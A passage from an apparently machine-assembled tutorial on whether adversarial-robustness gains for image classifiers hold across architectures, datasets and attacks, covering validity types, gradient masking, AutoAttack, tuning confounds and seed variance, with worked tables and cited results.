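# Does a robustness gain hold beyond one architecture and one dataset? Threats to validity and how generalisation is checked

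## What a robustness result claims and why one setting is not enough

Robustness is a machine learning model's capacity to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from the ones it learned from. An image classifier may label 95% of its test photographs correctly, then fail on most of the same photographs once someone shifts their pixel values by amounts too small to see. It may also fail on photographs from a new camera. Researchers have proposed many training methods to reduce such failures, and they usually evaluate a new one by comparing accuracy under some kind of stress with and without the method. Often the comparison covers one network design, one collection of images and one way of applying the stress. Such a comparison doesn't show whether the improvement would appear again with another network or other images, and sometimes it fails to do so.

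### Four kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness concerns adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines as inputs that an adversary designs to force an error. Suppose an attacker can change every pixel in a photograph of a ship by an amount no viewer would notice, and can read the network's weights to work out which changes do the most harm. If the classifier has no defence, the attacker can nearly always make it mislabel the ship, for example as a lorry. An adversarial robustness result means little without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system.

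Corruption robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate when something other than an adversary damages its input, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog or heavy compression. A traffic-sign classifier that still recognises a stop sign through a wet lens has some corruption robustness. These changes are often plainly visible and far larger than an attacker's, but nobody has searched for the ones that cause the most errors.

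A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The shift is natural when it comes from the world rather than from editing the images. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model developed at one hospital to diagnose pneumonia from chest radiographs, which may not generalise to other hospitals because their equipment and patients differ.

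For some inputs, the model has no right answer to give. If the pneumonia model receives a radiograph of a knee, the best outcome is a warning that the image is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), and a rule that flags them is an OOD detector. An object detector, by contrast, is a model that finds and labels objects in an image, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian in a street scene. Papers on robustness use "detector" for both, and an engineer can attach an OOD detector to an object detector, so the qualifier helps avoid confusion.

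### How the scores work

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each of them within stated limits. Written out for images:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of n test images, yᵢ is its correct label and δ is the alteration. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the attacker's budget ε is the limit on that change. A common budget for small images is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

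Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run an attack, which searches for an alteration that changes the model's answer, and count the images on which the search fails. The published figure is therefore accuracy against one attack (or one bundle of attacks). On the same test images, it can only match or overstate the true accuracy against every δ.

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, 2025). Among the robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy ranges from 27% to 64% at a budget of 8/255, while clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, ranges from 82% to 94%. On ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, robust accuracy covers almost the same range,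 26% to 64%, but at half the budget. A robust accuracy therefore means very little without its dataset and budget. When *VanillaBench* could directly compare a robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust model's clean accuracy was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

For corruptions and natural shifts, the score is usually accuracy on the damaged or newly collected images. OOD detectors need other measures because they sort inputs into familiar and unfamiliar instead of naming a class. A typical OOD detector gives each input a number, with higher meaning more familiar, and flags everything below a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets more familiar inputs pass, but also more unfamiliar ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of familiar inputs that pass (true positives) against the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass (false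 positives) as the threshold varies. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, FPR95, looks at a single one. Take 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, and set the threshold so that 950 of the familiar images pass. If 300 of the unfamiliar images pass as well, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better here. (Some papers treat the unfamiliar inputs as the positives, which changes what FPR95 measures, so it pays to check.)

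### The gain and its parts

To see the problem with a single test, suppose a team trains a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network with eighteen layers, on CIFAR-10 twice. The first run uses standard adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered, and the second adds a new defence to the same training. The team then attacks both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, using twenty steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under this attack, the baseline correctly classifies 50.0% of the 10,000 test images and the defended network 52.0%, a difference of 200 images.

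The numbers are made up but typical. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a real method, DALE. With it, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached nearly 52% accuracy against twenty-step PGD, almost two points above every baseline in the comparison. DALE has a margin that the user must set, and the margin that gave the highest robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 was not the best one on a ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family.

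A setting is one combination of architecture, training recipe, dataset and evaluator. The training recipe is everything about training other than architecture and data: the loss, the augmentation, the schedule, the regularisation. The evaluator is whatever applies the stress or does the flagging, whether an attack, a shift or a detector. Write R for the robustness score, a for the architecture, d for the dataset and e for the evaluator, and hold the rest of the recipe fixed. The gain is then

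g(a, d, e) = R(method; a, d, e) − R(baseline; a, d, e)

which in the invented example is 52.0 − 50.0 = 2.0 percentage points. For a measure such as FPR95, where lower is better, one can take 100% minus FPR95 as R, so that a positive gain always means an improvement.

Now pick a collection of settings, say ten architectures crossed with five datasets and four evaluators. The gain in any one of these 200 settings splits exactly into

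g(a, d, e) = m + A(a) + D(d) + E(e) + AD(a, d) + AE(a, e) + DE(d, e) + ADE(a, d, e)

The first term, m, is the average gain over the whole collection. A(a) is the average gain on architecture a minus m, and D(d) and E(e) are defined the same way for datasets and evaluators. The terms with two or three letters are interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, AD(a, d) is the average gain for one pairing of architecture and dataset minus m, A(a) and D(d). Every term except m averages to zero over each factor it depends on, so a positive value in one place means there is a negative value elsewhere.

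These terms are easy to misread because the gain is already a difference between robustness with the defence and robustness without it. If a ResNet-50 is three points more robust than a ResNet-18 both with and without the defence, those three points cancel and do not affect A. The term A(a) measures only how much more the defence helps one architecture than another. It is therefore also an interaction, between method and architecture, and every other term to the right of m is likewise an interaction with the method. Whether a gain generalises depends only on these interactions, not on whether some datasets are harder or some networks stronger overall.

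The team in the example has one number, 2.0, and the right-hand side has eight unknowns. Even if the collection is reduced to two architectures, the ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches), with dataset and attack fixed, the team's result fits more than one explanation. It may be that m is 2.0 and A is zero, so the defence adds two points to both architectures. Or m may be zero and A(ResNet-18) +2.0, in which case A(transformer) must be −2.0 and the defence lowers the transformer's score by two points. Training the ResNet-18 fifty more times would estimate the 2.0 more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. That requires measurements in other settings, and estimating the terms from those measurements is a separate statistical problem.

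Real gains vary in this way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a small module, A3, to a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, and under twenty-step PGD. CIFAR-100, a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Attack | TRADES alone | TRADES with A3 | Gain (points) |
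|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 57.83% | 58.50% | +0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 51.59% | 55.10% | +3.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 31.29% | 31.71% | +0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 20 steps | 27.44% | 29.61% | +2.17 |

All four gains are positive, which counts in the module's favour, but the largest is about eight times the smallest. Under PGD, the gain is larger on CIFAR-10 in points (3.51 against 2.17 on CIFAR-100) but smaller as a share of the baseline score (6.8% against 7.9%). Anyone who reports that a gain depends on the dataset therefore has to say how they measure the gain.

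### Claims about data, about a model and about a method

How far a result should generalise depends on what it is about. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, separates three activities: using a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, developing new methods, and making predictions inside one organisation. These correspond roughly to claims about a pattern in data, a training method and one trained model.

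To support a claim about a pattern in data, researchers use models as instruments. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds from a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Which model scored best matters little. The interesting conclusion would be that such outcomes are hard to predict at all, but that requires arguing that the models were diverse enough, the sample was large enough and the survey contained the relevant facts. A counterpart in robustness research would be the claim that CIFAR-10 labels depend partly on faint textures that a small alteration can overwrite.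 If only one architecture showed the weakness, the cause might be the architecture rather than the data.

A claim about one trained model concerns a particular file of weights, such as the claim that this network classifies 52.0% of these images correctly under this attack. Someone about to deploy that file needs exactly this information, and doesn't need to know whether a second training run would have turned out worse. Kapoor and colleagues observe that companies often just need to choose which of several models to put into production, and that the relationships those models have learned need not hold anywhere else.

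Most papers that propose a defence claim that adding it to training makes networks more robust. This is a claim about a training method rather than about any one network it produces. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, describe training several models on one dataset, ranking them, then training the same models again without fixing the random seed and finding a different winner. A claim about a method therefore has to hold after retraining, and if it is worded broadly, it also has to hold for new architectures and datasets. Even the narrower claim takes some care to establish. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, reviewed five tests for deciding whether one algorithm beats another on a particular learning task.

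The team with the 2.0-point gain wants to make a claim about its method. What it has measured is two trained models.

### Four types of validity

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from score to conclusion as a small formula: a measurement together with a set of assumptions implies an inference. The wider the inference, the more assumptions it needs. A scheme from the social sciences sorts such assumptions into four groups, and König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply it to research on models. They treat a change to training as a treatment, in the medical sense, and define its effect as

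τ(ψ) = E[outcome with the treatment | ψ] − E[outcome without it | ψ]

where E is the average over random variation between runs. This has the same form as the gain. The symbol ψ stands for everything controllable about training, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds; König and colleagues call all of that the training recipe, a broader use of the term than the one above. They had very large models in mind, for which the ideal experiment costs too much, but their four questions apply just as well to a ResNet-18.

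Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable given the number of runs and how noisy they are. The team trained each network once, and another pair of random starting points might have produced a difference of 0.5 points, or of 3. Internal validity concerns whether the method caused the difference. If the defended network also trained for thirty epochs longer, the extra training may have caused it instead. König and colleagues describe a similar case, in which newer models with a new architecture score better but the architecture may not be the reason.

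External validity, the main subject here, is whether the gain holds outside the tested settings. In the notation of König and colleagues, it concerns the gap between τ(ψ) and τ(ψ′), the effects of the same treatment under two recipes.

A result has construct validity if the score measures the kind of robustness that the claim is about. König and colleagues discuss privacy research that fine-tunes a finished model on private data, often over many passes, because this takes less compute than including the data in the original training. Repeated passes make a model memorise more, so this substitute tends to exaggerate how much private data leaks. They admit that the border between construct and external validity can be blurry. In their account, external validity concerns the same causal question under another recipe, while construct validity concerns cases where a substitute for the treatment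 or the outcome may change the question.

When a gain disappears under a different evaluator e, what that means for the original claim depends on how the evaluator changed. If the 2.0-point gain disappears under a stronger attack with the same budget and the same knowledge of the network, then twenty-step PGD was a poor measure of robust accuracy, and the failure is one of construct validity. If the gain instead disappears on foggy images, the claim about adversarial robustness stands, and only the broader claim that the defence makes networks "robust" in general fails.

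External validity covers two questions. The first is whether the defence helps on average across a population of settings, such as the image classifiers that people commonly train. Answering it means estimating an average such as m from a spread of settings that represents the population. The second is whether the defence helps a single named target, such as a hospital's own network on its own scans. That effect is one value of g, and statisticians speak of transporting a result to the target. König and colleagues show that the average effect and the effect for a given recipe are equal when the effect is the same everywhere, and may differ when the treatment interacts with other parts of the recipe. Suppose a defence adds 2 points on nine architectures and takes away 3 on a tenth. Its average gain is 1.5 points, but it would still harm a network built on the tenth architecture. Testing more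 settings makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not bring it closer to the effect on that network. A similar gap can arise when a small model is tested in place of a large one.

### How evaluations have failed

In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao and colleagues collected 107 papers that examine how some part of machine learning evaluates its methods, from computer vision and translation to recommender systems and reinforcement learning. They found the same faults recurring across fields that otherwise have little in common, and developed a taxonomy of failures with two branches. They use "internal validity" for everything that can go wrong within a single benchmark, including statistical problems, and "external validity" for whether results on one benchmark carry over to other problems.

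They list four sources of failure on the internal branch. First, implementations of the same algorithm can differ. Among three versions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 on a standard task, while another earned 500. Second, test sets can contain errors. In CIFAR-100, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set. Third, researchers can overfit to a test set by reusing it, though years of reuse have produced little or no overfitting on popular classification benchmarks. Fourth, baselines can be too weak. In adversarial robustness, plain PGD training with early stopping performed on par with newer methods.

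The external branch covers mismatches. A metric may not measure what people want to know, as when an automatic score ranks translations differently from human judges. A comparison with human performance on one dataset may not hold on similar problems. A dataset can also misrepresent the task. Some classifiers for collapsed lungs had learned to spot the chest drain used to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant subsets. A method that exploits such a quirk will show a gain on that dataset but may show none on another.

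Liao and colleagues also define algorithm transfer, the property that a portable gain needs, as the correlation between an algorithm's advantage over its baselines on one problem and its advantage on another. Their positive example is the ResNet, whose shortcut connections between layers beat an older design on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A year later, in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022) complained that researchers were giving more attention to internal validity, while claims of external validity were often not scrutinised.

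### Why single-setting tests are common

Computing time partly explains why some studies test only one setting. Each new architecture or dataset means training at least two more networks, and adversarial training is slow because it has to attack the network as it learns. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later switches on with a trigger, and tested a selection of these defences on three datasets and four architectures. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, which is beyond the means of smaller groups. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) lists its single dataset and single surrogate architecture as a limit on external validity, and gives hardware and time as the reasons for not repeating its runs with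 different random seeds.

Papers also reuse the same settings to keep their results comparable. A new defence has to beat the old ones, whose published scores are for particular networks and datasets. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a ResNet-18 on all three of its datasets and takes its training settings from earlier work, explicitly for a fair comparison. This is sensible for each paper but bad for the field as a whole. In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, CIFAR-10 was the predominant dataset and ResNets were the typical models. Most defences were tested on one to three types of model, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet. Abad and colleagues accept that this habit makes studies easier to compare, but worry that it produces defences that fit those few scenarios and little else. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark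 for adversarial robustness, raises a similar concern about attacks, noting that some may already have overfitted to an earlier testbed with two models per dataset.

Narrow evaluation is common outside backdoor research too. Liao and colleagues sampled 103 benchmarking papers from four large conferences and found that the average paper used 4.1 datasets, but more than 65% used three or fewer.

A single setting is still useful. It is the best place to isolate a cause, because a researcher who changes only the defence and holds the architecture, data, recipe and attack fixed rules out most other explanations for the difference. A comparison across many published models leaves those explanations open. One setting cannot establish that a defence helps every network, but it can refute that claim if the defence lowers robust accuracy in a well-run test. Starting with one setting can also save compute,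 since a gain that fails to appear in the setting its inventors chose hardly justifies a hundred further training runs. All of these uses require the two networks to differ only in the defence, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

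## Checking that the gain is real in the original setting

A gain that is only an artefact of measurement may still appear in other settings, which is the main reason to check the original setting before adding others. Suppose the new defence in the running example gained its 2 points only by interfering with the attack. It would probably interfere in the same way on a ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-100, and the team would measure a gain each time although none of its networks had become harder to fool.

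The check can also start with the two networks the team has already trained, and attacking them again takes far less computing than training new ones. A false gain usually comes from a weak attack, a baseline with worse training settings, or luck.

### How projected gradient descent works

Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. It relies on the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. With a budget ε and a step size α, the attack runs like this:

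1. Add random noise to the image, changing no pixel by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Pull any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and keep all values within the valid range. This is the projection in the attack's name.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

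In symbols, one round is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y) )

where L is the loss, y the correct label and Π the projection. Take a pixel with value 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The pixel may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

The case for trusting PGD comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around an image until the loss levelled off. It argued that because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, attacks that use them are "in some sense, universal" for current practice. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still described PGD as the standard benchmark attack. The argument depends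 on the gradient leading the attack towards inputs with higher loss, and a defence can prevent this.

### How a defence can mislead the attack

Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 2 and two other classes a score of 0 each. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the correct class a probability of about 79%. If every score the network produces is multiplied by 100, the predicted class stays the same for every image, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But each wrong class now has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the 32-bit numbers that most training code uses. The computer rounds it to zero and the gradient of the loss becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

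Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated it on a published CIFAR-10 network. The network's gradients vanished for almost every pixel, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of its answers, and PGD then gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness.

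Large scores are only one cause. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can obscure gradients. It can shatter them by including an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. It can randomise them by altering the image or the network at random on each pass. It can also feed the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, so that gradients explode or vanish. In the best-known case study, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all tested against attackers with full access to the network, and found that seven relied on obscured gradients.

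A common sign of masking is that a black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, does better than a white-box attack, which can read the weights and compute gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong indication of masking when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. The absence of such signs is less conclusive. Researchers routinely check a list of five, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case and so cannot rule masking out.

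A weak attack need not spoil a comparison. Write o for the amount by which the attack overstates robust accuracy. It may differ between the two networks, so

measured gain = true gain + (o for the defended network − o for the baseline)

If the attack misses equally many images on both networks, the errors cancel. The gain is overstated only to the extent that the defence makes the attack miss more images.

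### AutoAttack and what it found

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such failures easier to detect. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so they need no tuning, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image it has found. One version uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log of the probability of the correct class. The other uses a loss that rescaling cannot flatten, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

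DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so nothing changes. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

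Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed much more computation. The robust accuracy of one network for handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on six networks with random components, attacking three of them at two perturbation budgets. Every score was lower than reported, seven of the nine by more than 10 points.

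The table lists five of the CIFAR-10 networks, named after the researchers who trained them. The budget is 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost the same. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | Originally reported | All four | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (2018) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
| Carmon (2019) | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 |
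| Atzmon (2019) | 81.30 | 43.17 | 40.22 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 |
| Xiao (2020) | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 |

The first two rows are adversarially trained networks, the second with additional data. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of each by about 3 points, so Carmon's lead over Madry's barely changed, from 15.46 to 15.49 points. Wang and Zhang's network had a reported lead of almost 20 points over Madry's but ended 17 points behind it. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy achieved almost nothing against Atzmon's network, the one with the vanishing gradients, but halved its accuracy with the other loss. FAB did not fool Xiao's network on any additional images, while Square Attack, which uses the least information, was the most effective against it. An evaluation that used only one of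 these attacks could have been badly wrong for at least one network in the table.

A gain can be false even when the defence is not broken. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a shortcut that ends each attack early during training. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the same pairing as the running example. In one version, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56% while robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 53.58% to 53.22%, so the shortcut seemed to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

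### Why adapted attacks are still needed

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, and a defence may happen to defeat all of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. For example, if the defence rounds pixel values before classifying, the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing gradients. If it adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many passes, as Croce and Hein did over 20 passes for the randomised networks.

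Designing an adaptive attack takes skill. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' inventors had already attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A successful adaptive attack refutes a claimed gain, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough, so it helps to have someone other than the defence's inventors make the attempt. Defences for language models need re-evaluation with stronger attacks for the same reason.

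### Choosing an implementation of the attack

Even a good attack can fail because of how it is implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack was allowed a total of 2,000 forward passes (which compute the network's answer) and backward passes (which compute a gradient) per image.

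For each image, AttackBench records the smallest alteration with which an attack fooled the network. That gives a curve of robust accuracy against the budget, and a strong attack has little area under its curve. The reference is an imaginary best attack that takes, for every image, the smallest alteration that any of the implementations found. The score, which they call optimality, is

optimality = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the best curve)

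where B is the network's clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the best curve reaches zero at 20 pixel steps, so that B is 1,800. If the best curve has an area of 600 and the attack's curve 900, its optimality is 900/1,200, or 75%. AttackBench averages this over the networks and ranks the implementations. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the collection did better on any image.

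On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on the largest change to any pixel, the two versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%, while single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. More surprisingly, scores also differed between implementations of the same attack. When the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in a library called ART. By default, ART restarts the attack from five random points where the original uses one, and the restarts used up the allowed computation. A larger allowance would presumably reduce this penalty. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1%, against 97% for a library called AdvLib, which uses the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy.

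Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A quick test exposes many such faults. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the whole image, so robust accuracy must fall to zero, and an attack that leaves it higher isn't working. One implementation in the collection fooled the networks on only 42.9% of images under these conditions. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) urge users to audit an implementation before relying on it. In the running example, "twenty-step PGD" is therefore an incomplete description until the team adds the library, the loss, the step size and the number of restarts.

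The same idea allows a test of AutoAttack itself, which does not measure how far its result is from the worst case. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled combinations of attacks on 17 networks and tried them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 under the usual per-pixel limit, and on 12 or 13 under two other ways of measuring the alteration. Under the per-pixel limit there was little room to improve on AutoAttack, whose optimality was already between 98.3% and 99.7%. So for ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack still looks close to the best that known attacks can do. It matters more for a small gain that changing the budget also changed the ranking of nearly every defence, and on ImageNet all ten networks moved by at least two places. A 2-point gain at 8/255 should therefore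 come with results at a few smaller and larger budgets.

### Unequal tuning

A robustness gain can hold under every attack and still not come from the method. In Croce and Hein's results, the published TRADES network led Madry's PGD-trained network by 9 points under AutoAttack, 53.08% against 44.04%. Both figures were sound, but the networks came from different papers with different training settings.

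Pang and colleagues found that training settings were highly inconsistent across tens of adversarial training methods. The 21 methods they list used between 30 and 300 passes through the training data, batches of 32 to 256 images, and three different values of weight decay, a setting that pulls the network's weights towards zero during training. When Pang and colleagues changed only the weight decay of a large network on CIFAR-10, from 0.0005 to 0.0001, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 56.60% to 49.45%. Clean accuracy hardly changed (86.07% and 85.87%), so it would not have revealed the drop.

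Their results let us calculate how much TRADES gains over plain PGD training with the same architecture. The table shows this gain for two values of weight decay, with accuracy under AutoAttack in brackets.

| | PGD training, 0.0002 (48.72%) | PGD training, 0.0005 (52.19%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 0.0002 (50.94%) | +2.22 | −1.25 |
| TRADES, 0.0005 (53.83%) | +5.11 | +1.64 |

TRADES leads by about 2 points when both methods use the same weight decay. When they use different weight decays, the gap ranges from −1.25 to +5.11 points, so the choice of weight decay can more than double the gain or reverse it. Most of the 9-point gap between the published networks seems to have come from the settings.

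The length of training causes the same kind of problem. Training an ordinary network for longer usually does no harm, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can make an adversarially trained network less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the point in training where its robust accuracy on held-out images was highest.

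With the architecture and attack from the TRADES paper, plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% the paper reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all recent algorithmic gains over PGD training.

That comparison was also flawed. Pang and colleagues pointed out that the TRADES code already used early stopping, and that Rice and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0005 where TRADES used 0.0002. Part of the baseline's improvement therefore came from better settings. The 1.64 points in the table suggest that TRADES has a real advantage, though a much smaller one than it first appeared.

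Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added up to 50 million artificial images to the CIFAR-10 training data in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Without these images, a network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.68 points lower at the end of training than at its best checkpoint. With 20 million, the difference stayed below 0.3 points, and training for 2,400 passes instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from about 64% to 67%. The best batch size also changed. An earlier study had settled on 128, but with 5 million artificial images, 2,048 was better by 1.6 points. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 2020 settings as the "fair" ones in a modern pipeline. Batch size and training length can still shift the score by as much as a typical gain.

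The team's 2-point gain could come from unequal tuning, if it took the baseline's settings from an older paper but spent two weeks adjusting the defence. It could also come from robust overfitting, if the team trained both networks to the last pass and the new defence only slowed the overfitting slightly. Early stopping might then raise the baseline by several points and the defended network by less, and the gain would disappear.

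Giving both networks identical settings can be unfair, because settings that suit the baseline may hide a real improvement, as Pang and colleagues also warn. A better rule is to tune both methods using the same list of settings, the same number of trials and the same held-out images for choosing among them. The result under identical settings is also worth reporting, because if the two comparisons disagree, the gain depends on the tuning.

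### Chance

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different robust accuracies. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training images, the random crops and flips, and the starting points of the attacks used during training.

Authors rarely measure how much results vary between runs, because of the computing time. Wang and colleagues could not repeat every experiment, but they trained one network five times and got a robust accuracy of 63.35% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. With variation that small, a 2-point gain from a single pair of runs would be safe, but this was one large network trained with a million artificial images, and other cases are less stable. When Rice and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images, robust error over the last five passes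 of training averaged 47.1% ± 4.32, so the final score depended heavily on when training ended. The team therefore has to measure the variation in its own setting.

Suppose it trains both networks with five seeds each and gets these invented robust accuracies:

| Seed | Baseline | With defence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 1.4 |
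| 4 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 51.5 | 1.5 |

The first row is the original result, and it was a lucky one. To find the uncertainty of the 1.5-point mean gain, compute the variance s² in each arm: square each run's distance from its arm's mean, add up the squares and divide by the number of runs minus one. This gives 0.185 for the baseline and 0.215 for the defence. With n runs in each arm, the standard error of the gain is

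SE = √(s²_defence/n + s²_baseline/n) = √(0.215/5 + 0.185/5) ≈ 0.28 points

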